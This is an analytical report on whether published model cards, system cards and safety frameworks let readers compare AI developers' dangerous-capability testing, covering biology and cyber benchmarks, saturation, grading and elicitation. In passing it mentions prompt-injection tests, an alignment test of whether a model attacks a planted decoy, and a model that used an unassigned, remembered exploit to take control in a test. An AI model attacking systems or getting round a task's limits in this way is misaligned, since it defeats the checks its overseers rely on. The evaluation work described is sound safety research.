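# Standard reporting formats and the comparison of AI developers' safety practices

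## What has to match before two developers can be compared?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish reports on how they test those models for dangerous abilities and guard against misuse. Each company chooses its own tests, vocabulary and layout, so an outsider may struggle to tell a more careful developer from a less careful one.

Suppose a reader wants to know, from published documents alone, whether Anthropic or OpenAI better handles the risk that someone will use its models to help make a biological weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, a level it calls "CB-1". Anthropic places the model below "CB-2", the level at which it could stand in for the rare experts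 needed to develop new weapons. OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The reader cannot tell from these labels alone whether "High" and "CB-1" mark the same level of danger, whether the two companies ran similar tests, or whose safeguards work better.

### The documents

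A model card is a short, structured description of a model, its intended use and its test results. A system card is a longer document that a frontier developer publishes with a release, covering safety tests, safeguards and the decision to deploy. A safety framework is a standing policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which readers need to fully understand labels such as CB-1 in the company's system card.

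A document's title is a poor guide to what it contains. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprints of Trust* that Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that work much as system cards do, while Google prefers the name model card. Meta had 22 system cards, many of them about the software that ranks posts on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic has added another type, the risk report, in which it argues for its overall judgment of danger. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from page 17 to past page 80.

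### From model cards to system cards

Model cards were much shorter at first. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed one or two pages under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They pointed out that makers of electronic components issue datasheets giving a part's performance under different test conditions, whereas machine learning had no standard stress tests or reporting format. They expected that if cards became normal practice, users could "compare and contrast different models in a well-informed way".

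"Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and colleagues, gives two worked examples, both for narrow models. One model detects smiles in photographs, and its card reports four error rates at a fixed cut-off, broken down by age and gender. The other scores online comments for toxicity, and its card reports how well the scores separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The cards share their headings, but a reader couldn't use them to rank the two models because they report different measures. The toxicity card does allow a comparison between versions 1 and 5 of the same classifier, because both were tested on the same set of artificial sentences and scored with the same measure. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better.

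Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardize model cards tightly enough to prevent misleading accounts of results, and they recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

System cards grew out of a complaint that a card about the model alone leaves out too much. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalizing the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole chain from data to model to product. Frontier developers then applied the form to models with no single intended use, and the documents grew longer. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the assessment of the most dangerous capabilities begins on page 71, after chapters on health advice, factual errors, deception and other topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published ten weeks later, uses a different order, with the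 biology material on pages 7 to 22, as Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Even a reader who follows a single company therefore has to search for the matching passages. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) complain in *EvalCards* that system cards are often so long and complex that the people who most need them underuse them.

### A narrower case: an image classifier

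By contrast, on 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier with one narrow task, flagging images that may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Anyone can score its performance with two standard measures. Recall is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive.

Measures this clear make it possible to quantify weaknesses. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. Another developer could measure its own classifier's recall by race on the same images and publish comparable figures.

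Even so, agreed measures can mislead when the conditions differ. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that the card includes an explanation of why precision on a test set can look very different on real traffic. (ROOST builds open-source tools for online safety teams.) Much of the difference can come from simple arithmetic. If *r* is recall, *f* the share of harmless images wrongly flagged, and *p* the share of all images that are abusive, then

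precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set where half the images are abusive, its precision is about 99%. On a platform where one image in a thousand is abusive, its precision is about 8%. A buyer therefore can't tell which of two products is better by comparing one vendor's precision on a test set with another's precision on live traffic.

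Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) lists results from OpenAI's early partners that have the same problem. At one company, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Another reported that one flagged case in four led to a ban. A third found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These are a precision figure, an enforcement rate and a recall figure for one type of image, so nobody can rank them. OpenAI's comparison with its own older tool is more informative. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images while finding about as many abusive ones, so a flag from the new tool would be about twice as likely to be right.

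Other makers of such classifiers publish no model cards. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can therefore tell whether their classifiers do better or worse on the images that OpenAI's misses. The products may also differ slightly in what they look for. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) explains that some vendors train on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, a method that can miss abuse where the child's face is out of view.

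### Four conditions for a comparison

A difference between two published results reflects a difference between the two developers only if the results match in scope, measurement, decision rule and access.

Scope matches when both developers tested for the same risks. OpenAI's biology chapter includes Bio-Probe, an exploratory in-house test of whether a model can predict which research hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a competitor tests only for help with known weapons, readers can't infer from the missing result whether its model has good experimental judgment.

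Two developers' scores are comparable only if they come from the same test run under the same conditions. Dhar and colleagues found that developers often publish a score without stating which metric they used or how they phrased the questions to the model, and phrasing alone can shift a score considerably. The version of the product tested matters just as much. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model, which share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, asked them for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. An early variant with the separate biological filters switched off rarely refused, while every variant with full production safeguards refused. Readers therefore can't interpret a refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" without knowing which variant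 produced it.

Two developers have a common decision rule when they attach the same meaning to a result. "High" and "CB-1" are not defined by a common rule, so two companies could see identical test scores and put them in different categories. The rule can also change within one company. Anthropic's August risk report has a section on its updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so readers comparing its verdicts from before and after the update have to account for the change.

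Access means that the person making the comparison can read the relevant material. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments receive details of development and deployment, while information on risks and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to developers that submit reports themselves. There are good security reasons for these limits, but they would let a regulator compare two companies on information that a hospital or bank choosing between their products would never see.

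A comparison can meet some of these conditions and fail others. OpenAI's image classifier has clear measures, but no rival has published figures to compare them with. In biology, both companies publish at length, but it is unclear whether their tests and labels correspond.

### Formats and protocols, models and practices

A common reporting format fixes what a report must state and in what form, while a common protocol is one test run in the same way on several developers' models. Dhar and colleagues propose a reporting format. Their template requires developers to name the ability tested, the benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), the metric and the style of prompting, but lets them choose the benchmarks. Two companies could therefore complete it faithfully and have no test in common. The template would still help, because readers could quickly see that the tests differ.

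François and colleagues describe something closer to a protocol for child-safety tools. A trusted body would keep a secure set of verified images, test the classifiers that developers submit, and return the results in a standard layout. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarking in its card. Scores from such a service would be comparable even if one company published them in a report and another in a blog post. But a protocol covers only what someone has built a test for, and much of what the reader in the biology example wants to know is not a test score.

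Comparing developers' safety practices is different from comparing their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of the underlying model's knowledge of biology would rate them equally, although the risk of releasing each to the public is quite different. A developer whose model scores higher on a test of dangerous knowledge may likewise be more careful than its competitor, if it controls access better.

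Some evidence about safety practices comes from individual events. When SecureBio told OpenAI that the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra was not refusing, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. The episode counts in favor of OpenAI's responsiveness and against its earlier checks, and it is hard to see where a standard form would record it.

### The argument from competition

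The case for a standard reporting format rests largely on competition. Suppose one developer spends more than its rival on testing and safeguards, and releases its models later as a result. Customers, investors and regulators can favor the more careful developer only if they can see the difference. Otherwise, it gets nothing in return for the extra spending and delay, while its rival saves time and money. This argument implies that competitive pressure cannot reward safer developers without a standard reporting format, which is the claim to be tested.

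François and colleagues support this with the history of model cards. They say the cards spread through general machine learning because hundreds of models were competing for users, who needed reliable information to choose between similar products and passed over suppliers that did not provide it. Child-safety tools faced no such pressure, they say, because there were fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen abuse images and switching suppliers was expensive. The account is plausible, but it comes from advocates: Mitchell led the original model card paper, and François is the founding president of ROOST. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, provides some independent support. It found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which suggests that users reward documentation. This does not show that users reward safety, since a well-documented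 model can still be dangerous.

François and colleagues also describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to be the first to publish imperfect figures when its competitors publish none. This strengthens the case for a common format. OpenAI has published its 61.3%, and a hasty buyer could hold that figure against it and choose a competitor whose classifier has worse, unpublished results. A shared format would at least show that the competitor had published no figures. Coop, ROOST's free tool for reviewing flagged content, already does this by including a model card slot for every outside classifier, even if the fields are empty.

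Kolt and colleagues expect reporting to push less cautious developers to invest in safety because outside experts could check their claims. Developers could face this pressure even if no customers read their system cards.

A standard format may be unnecessary, because an outside body can make the comparison itself. SecureBio ran its own benchmarks on GPT-6.2 Astra and compared the results with those of earlier models, without relying on the layout of OpenAI's reports. An outside body that did the same across companies could give buyers a ranking even if each developer kept its own format for system cards.

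A standard format may not be enough to make two developers comparable. Reporting checklists and legal duties to publish can both increase disclosure, but Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a company meets a requirement by disclosing something incomplete, flattering or methodologically weak. Even if two developers honestly filled in every field of the same form, one could enter "High" and the other "CB-1", and a buyer would still not know which had the biological risk under better control.

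## Do developers test for the same things?

Developers assign labels such as "High" and "CB-1" after testing a model, and each developer chooses its own tests. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, published in the Substack newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards, totaling about 476,000 words, along with supporting release pages and evaluation reports. They then tried to fit the most useful evidence about each model into the space of a trading card.

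The system cards in the collection averaged about 30,700 words. That average presumably leaves out the shorter model cards, since all 22 documents total 476,000 words, or about 21,600 each. Some documents reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Some concentrated on what the model can do, while others gave more space to safety tests, the model's behavior or the decision to release it. Campsie and colleagues concluded that two releases can both include long tables of results and still provide little evidence for comparing them directly.

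The project's website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, now indexes 28 models from nine developers. The entry for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gives the word count of the model's documentation, a capability score, a short verdict on its abilities and selected benchmark results. The word counts are firmer evidence than the scores and verdicts, which depend on what the authors considered useful. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the 28 models, so an average across all the models mostly describes those two companies.

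xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covered malicious use, loss of control, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6, which xAI released that August, the first Grok model with extensive documentation, a claim that needs qualifying given the earlier card.

### Shared risks, separate tests

The developers broadly agree on which risks to look for. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists CBRN, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and adds an exploratory approach to misalignment. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement in its GPT-6.2 card.

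Developers' risk categories don't fully match. Google DeepMind and xAI both treat harmful manipulation as a separate risk category, but it isn't one of OpenAI's three tracked categories. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section commentary on Anthropic's newest card, shows that the card covers malicious influence campaigns in a chapter on the safety of AI agents. Developers that use the same heading may also not test for the same risks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI developers, found that Anthropic's testing under "Biosecurity & Chemical Risk" included no evaluations of chemical risk.

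Developers differ more in the individual tests they use. The table lists biology and cyberattack tests that Anthropic and OpenAI named between June and November 2026. Anthropic's come from its system cards for versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. OpenAI's come from its system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, publicity for the GPT-6 Astra launch, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research. The list is not exhaustive. Labels in brackets show where a test came from, if that is clear, and "shared" means both companies have results on a test of that name.

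| Developer | Biology | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Virology Capabilities Test (outside contribution); exercise with expert teams | ExploitBench (shared); ExploitGym (shared); OSS-Fuzz (public software); Firefox 147 (public software) |
| OpenAI | Bio-Probe (in-house, private data); EUREKA-Bench (in-house); simulated lab automation (outside); novel-threat exercise (invited experts, findings withheld); ProtocolQA Open-Ended (adapted from a public benchmark); TroubleshootingBench; biorisk knowledge; multi-select virology troubleshooting; AAV capsid packaging; SHP2 protein function; coronavirus cell entry; phage-plasmid co-evolution | ExploitBench (shared); ExploitGym (shared); attacks on unknown flaws in real software (in-house, details withheld); FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and Atomic Challenges (outside) |

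Of the eight cyberattack entries, two appear for both companies. Of the fourteen biology entries, none does.

Some biology tests are similar across developers. Anthropic used the Virology Capabilities Test, with a contribution from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, in judging whether Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reached CB-1. OpenAI's multi-select virology troubleshooting test may use similar questions, but the similar name doesn't establish that the two scores come from the same test. Anthropic also ran part of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice biology questions, in 2025. OpenAI uses an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench.

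The two shared cyber tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, look more promising. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms its own Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including these two. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Readers still have to check what a test is for, because OpenAI also uses difficult ExploitGym problems in the alignment chapter of its system card to see whether a model will attack a planted decoy. A good result there shows restraint, not the hacking skill that a high score on ExploitGym itself shows.

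### Two ways of asking about new biological threats

Both companies test whether a model could help invent a new biological threat, but their latest tests differ widely.

Anthropic gave expert teams up to 16 hours to work with Claude Mythos 5.2 on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders scored the teams' reports. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the time without the model. Anthropic also found that the model often overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

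OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. It asked them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialized knowledge might. Turner quotes their overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

Both exercises found that the models were weak at original ideas, which is mildly reassuring. But they don't show which model is more dangerous, because Anthropic measured what experts could do with many hours of help from a model, while OpenAI measured what a model would produce in response to simple prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra might have done much better with expert teams, and Mythos 5.2 might have done worse with minimal prompts. Anthropic also published scores and time estimates, while OpenAI published a verdict.

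### What a missing result can mean

A test may appear in one company's card and not in another's for several reasons. The second company may never have run it, as with Anthropic and chemical risk in 2025. It may have withheld the findings as hazardous, as OpenAI did with the details of its pandemic exercise. It may have dropped the test because its models had become too good at it, or published the result elsewhere. It may also have run the test, disliked the result and left it out, which an outsider usually can't distinguish from the other cases.

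Selective reporting can make the less open company look safer. Suppose two equally careful companies each run ten tests, and every test has a one in five chance of giving a worrying result. If one company publishes everything and the other publishes only good results, the first will report two worrying results on average, while the second will report about eight good results and no worrying ones. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI did this with the tests in the table, but readers can't rule it out from documents in which developers choose what to include.

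Sometimes a developer reports no tests on a whole subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) recorded more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, including long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire bioweapons. The entry for DeepSeek's R1 was "None". Outsiders therefore had no published results from which to judge R1's risks in this area, though the entry does not show that R1 was more dangerous or that DeepSeek had never tested it.

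A company can also decide that a model needs no report. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a technical safety report on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. That judgment may have been reasonable, but OpenAI made it itself, and another company could decide differently about a similar model.

In its newest card, for GPT-6.2, OpenAI separates the tests it uses to assess a capability threshold from "additional informational assessments". This makes it easier to spot when the next card omits a test that OpenAI once relied on. Readers still won't know about tests that OpenAI ran but never mentioned.

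### Why developers build their own tests

One reason developers use private or in-house tests is to avoid leakage. If a benchmark's questions and answers circulate online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may score well by recalling the answers. Bio-Probe's unpublished results make recall very unlikely, but there are only 21 of them, so a few lucky or unlucky predictions could noticeably change a model's score.

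Existing tests may also miss a new risk. Campsie and colleagues accept this, and say that developers often introduce tests because the old ones no longer capture what concerns them. For example, EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology, and scores each method's novelty separately from its accuracy. Turner's extracts show that OpenAI built the test because it believed scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee.

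Some useful tests depend on material that only one company has. OpenAI tests whether its models can find 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra found 32 of them (78.05%). This test is probably better evidence about AI research at OpenAI than an artificial exercise. Anthropic could build a similar test from its own bugs, but if its model scored 85%, readers couldn't tell whether the model was better than OpenAI's or the bugs were easier.

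Test material can also be dangerous to publish. In one evaluation, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to attack an operating system with strengthened defenses. Within 12 hours, the model had found several unknown flaws and written a working exploit that gave it greater control of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers but withheld the product names and technical details, because attackers could use them against any systems still unpatched.

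These are good reasons to keep test content from the public, but weaker reasons for a developer to write, run and grade a test alone. An outside organization can also keep questions secret and handle dangerous material, and it can give the same test to several companies. For example, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, ran FrontierCyber on GPT-6 Astra. The successful attacks exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but OpenAI could still publish useful figures. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It made no successful attack on a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

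In-house testing is easiest to defend when a test is new and researchers need room to experiment. Sequitur Research, an outside group, tested how much of a multi-week laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out in simulation, and OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would be concerning. Once a company relies on a test to decide whether a model is safe to release, it has much less reason to keep the test private.

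Outsiders also can't check a private test for mistakes, so they depend on the developer to find them. In the weeks after it published the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. It also found that some problems in OPQA, an older test of AI research ability, had no solution under the test conditions. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed both errors.

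A developer that brings in outside testers still controls the choice of tests, because it decides whom to admit before release and can choose different testers from its rivals. But some testers have worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureBio helped develop virology tasks for Anthropic in 2025 and tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed to recent cards from both companies. The two developers therefore have more testers in common than the table of tests suggests, although a shared tester may run different tests for each.

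### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models all score so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Tests are now becoming saturated within months. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, while Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the previous month, scored 40%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 100% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. ExploitBench is one of the two cyber tests that Anthropic and OpenAI share, and if two future models both score 100% on it, the results won't show which is better at hacking.

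Outside testers have the same problem. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the model solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cybersecurity test in that time. The institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

Developers replace old tests as models improve. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, because recent models scored at or near the maximum. It had already introduced harder tests of how models handle harmful requests, for much the same reason. It also kept the most informative tasks from MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, and swapped others for newer ones, leaving 72 problems. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable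 with the latest ones.

When a developer replaces a test, its new results can't be compared with its old ones. It can fix this for its own models by running the old ones on the new test, and OpenAI does this. Its table of how often models safely handle biology requests gives results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But to compare its models with Anthropic's on the new test, OpenAI would have to run the test on Anthropic's models, or Anthropic would have to adopt it.

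Saturation tends to reduce the overlap between developers' tests. A test usually takes time to spread between companies, and by then the best models may have mastered it. The tests that still separate models are often the newest, which fewer companies have had time to adopt. One remedy is to use tests with a range of difficulties. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks in Irregular's Atomic Challenges but only 38% of FrontierCyber, so the harder set can still measure progress after the easier one is saturated.

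Differences between scores near the maximum can still matter, particularly for safeguards. On one set of prompt injection attacks, OpenAI's models improved from resisting 96.23% to resisting 99.79%. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18, which is a large difference for a product that faces many attacks. Developers could make such gains easier to see by reporting failure rates and the number of attempts.

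### One document or several

Counting the tests in each company's main document can also mislead readers, because developers divide the material among documents differently. Google DeepMind issued both a framework report and a model card for Gemini 3 Pro. The stated purpose of both its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is to give "essential information". According to the company's web page *Frontier Safety*, the safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations, while the model cards summarize them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) refers readers to a third type of document, a technical report similar to an academic paper, for more detail on the Gemini 2.5 models.

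Comparing a Google model card with an Anthropic system card would make Google look less thorough than it is, because the model card leaves out material in Google's framework report. Including that report would make the comparison fairer, but it would still omit the part of Anthropic's case that appears in separate risk reports.

OpenAI's evidence is also spread across several documents. OpenAI described some of its cybersecurity work in *Path to Astra* before it published the system card, and later added appendices to the card for the related models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and for a product called dots. SecureBio published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 December 2026, about two weeks after the model's release, and put the full benchmark results in a separate technical report. It found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities, with no distinct jump. Someone who reads only OpenAI's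 own documents may miss this important evidence.

These differences make length a poor measure of disclosure. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong commentary, Anthropic's card for those models runs to more than 200 pages. Free Systems puts the documentation for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. That is OpenAI's longest card in the collection, but it is shorter than the average system card, largely because Anthropic's cards are so long. A ranking by length would put Anthropic first without showing that it had tested more thoroughly for any particular danger. About 27 pages of the GPT-6 Astra card cover how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, which is valuable but doesn't help compare biology tests.

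Very short documents deserve suspicion. Fortune reported that AI safety experts criticized Meta's card for Llama 4, which was similar in length and detail to the one Google had just published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Beyond a certain length, though, extra pages matter less than whether a developer states how many tasks a test had, how the model did and how earlier models compared. OpenAI gives all of that for FrontierCyber in one paragraph, but Mowshowitz read Anthropic's long card for Mythos 5.2 and still had to ask what higher score would have triggered the next biology threshold.

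## When two developers report the same test, can the scores be compared?

Two developers can report scores on tests with the same name but have measured different things. Each developer decides which version of the test to use, how to put the questions to the model, how many attempts to allow and how to mark the answers. These choices can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models' scores.

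### One virology test in three system cards

In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark that covers practical problems in the virology laboratory. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and lists several statements. In the single-answer version, the model has to pick one correct statement. In the multiple-answer version, it gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

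OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, published in April 2025, reports results on 350 questions from the single-answer version. Every model OpenAI tested, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. In May, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the multiple-answer version, with ten worked examples in the prompt, and compared the result with an expert average of 22.1%. Google's *Gemini 2.5* technical report gives single-answer results averaged over 100 runs, with the answer choices shuffled each time. It compares Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models.

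Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the three companies' cards against a reporting checklist called STREAM. Google gave labeled confidence intervals for its virology score but no human baseline (the score of people on the same test), so readers couldn't tell how Gemini compared with an expert. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no labeled confidence intervals, so readers couldn't tell how much of a small difference between models might be chance.

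A human baseline also applies only to the version of the test that the people took. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart to show how much such scores would help, but, as they note, their virology score came from the harder, multiple-answer version. If they had used the 40% expert score that OpenAI reported for the easier version, Gemini's lead over the experts would have been about 18 points smaller.

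### How the easier version hid an improvement

OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer version, which suggested no progress in virology. SecureBio later tested both models on the multiple-answer version, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

A model can get a single-answer question right by recognizing the one true statement or ruling out the others, even if it would misjudge some of them. The multiple-answer version tests its judgment of every statement. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each independently. A model that is right about 85% of statements will get 0.85⁵, or 44%, of the questions fully right, while one that is right about 81% will get 0.81⁵, or 35%. A four-point gap on single statements therefore becomes a nine-point gap on whole questions. Guessing also helps less, because a random guess succeeds one time in five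 when one of five statements is the answer, but only about one time in 32 when the model has to judge all five correctly. The numbers are invented to match the scores, and a real model's errors are not independent, but requiring every judgment to be correct affects real scores in the same way.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may already have been saturated at 59%. A test can saturate well below 100% if the remaining questions are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. The answer format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI ran the easier version and SecureBio ran the harder one, and their sets of questions differed slightly.

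By September 2026, OpenAI had switched to the multiple-answer version, with 322 questions, for its GPT-6 Astra card. It calls the test "multimodal troubleshooting virology", so a reader who matched tests by name would miss that Anthropic uses it too. The companies have also judged scores against different human results. Anthropic's 2025 bar was the expert average of 22.1%, while OpenAI now uses 31%, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile. A model that scored 25% would therefore pass Anthropic's bar but not OpenAI's.

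### Which questions, and who marks the answers

Developers may run only part of a benchmark, and benchmarks change over time. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it charted results for the full Virology Capabilities Test separately from results for the questions without images. A developer that ran only the questions without images could still call the result a Virology Capabilities Test score. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the May 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws. That version contains 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines, while the latest version also has tasks on Linux.

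Even identical questions can be easier for one model than another, because one may have been trained on the answers. ExploitBench asks a model to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control. OpenAI believes that such exposure may have inflated the model's 100% score, and it built a second test set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. A rival model with a later cutoff might have been trained on those flaws too.

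Even when developers use the same questions, differences in grading can make their scores hard to compare. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro couldn't reliably identify the cause of a flaw, which capped scores, so it added an AI agent to check. It also adjusted its ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard more closely, which raised scores slightly. Both changes look like improvements, but a developer that kept the old grading methods would get lower scores for the same work.

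Human graders can disagree as well. In 2025, Anthropic tested its models on 33 questions about biological weapons, which Deloitte staff wrote and outside experts marked. Claude Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 questions, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat them on 18. Anthropic warned that human grading made the scores unreliable.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare, but allows more flexibility in how they obtain the answers.

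### Drawing out a model's ability

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Identical conditions can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another, and a poor score is then weak evidence of what the second model could do. The International Network therefore advises matching the conditions to the purpose of the test. Someone choosing between two products for a particular job may want the same settings for both, while someone assessing danger needs to know what each model can do at its best. But if each developer tunes the test for its own model, the score also depends on how much effort the developer put into elicitation.

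The software that passes a model its instructions, runs its tools and manages its memory, often called a harness or scaffold, can greatly affect the model's test score. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, the organization ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on its ARC-AGI-3 test, and 99% with a new adapter connecting the model to the test. A reader who compared one developer's 63% with another's 99% might easily infer a large difference in ability when only the software differed.

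Web access also makes scores harder to compare. On a 2025 test of practical laboratory knowledge, browsing raised o3's score by 7% but did not improve the smaller o4-mini's. OpenAI warned that a model with web access may look up an answer it could not have worked out. Browsing is therefore a poor choice for a test of reasoning, though a real attacker could browse too.

Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering, and a higher setting does not always produce a better score. Anthropic first reported that Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, at "max" effort, then corrected this to "high" two days later. Campsie and colleagues list reasoning effort among the conditions that differ between companies' reports of the same benchmark.

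The number of attempts can change a score just as much. If a model has a probability *q* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*.

A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 93% chance in twelve. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists differences in how developers handled repeated attempts. Anthropic allowed five attempts on a long virology task, while OpenAI allowed twelve on hacking challenges and scored the most common of 32 answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Google counted a hacking challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 50 attempts worked.

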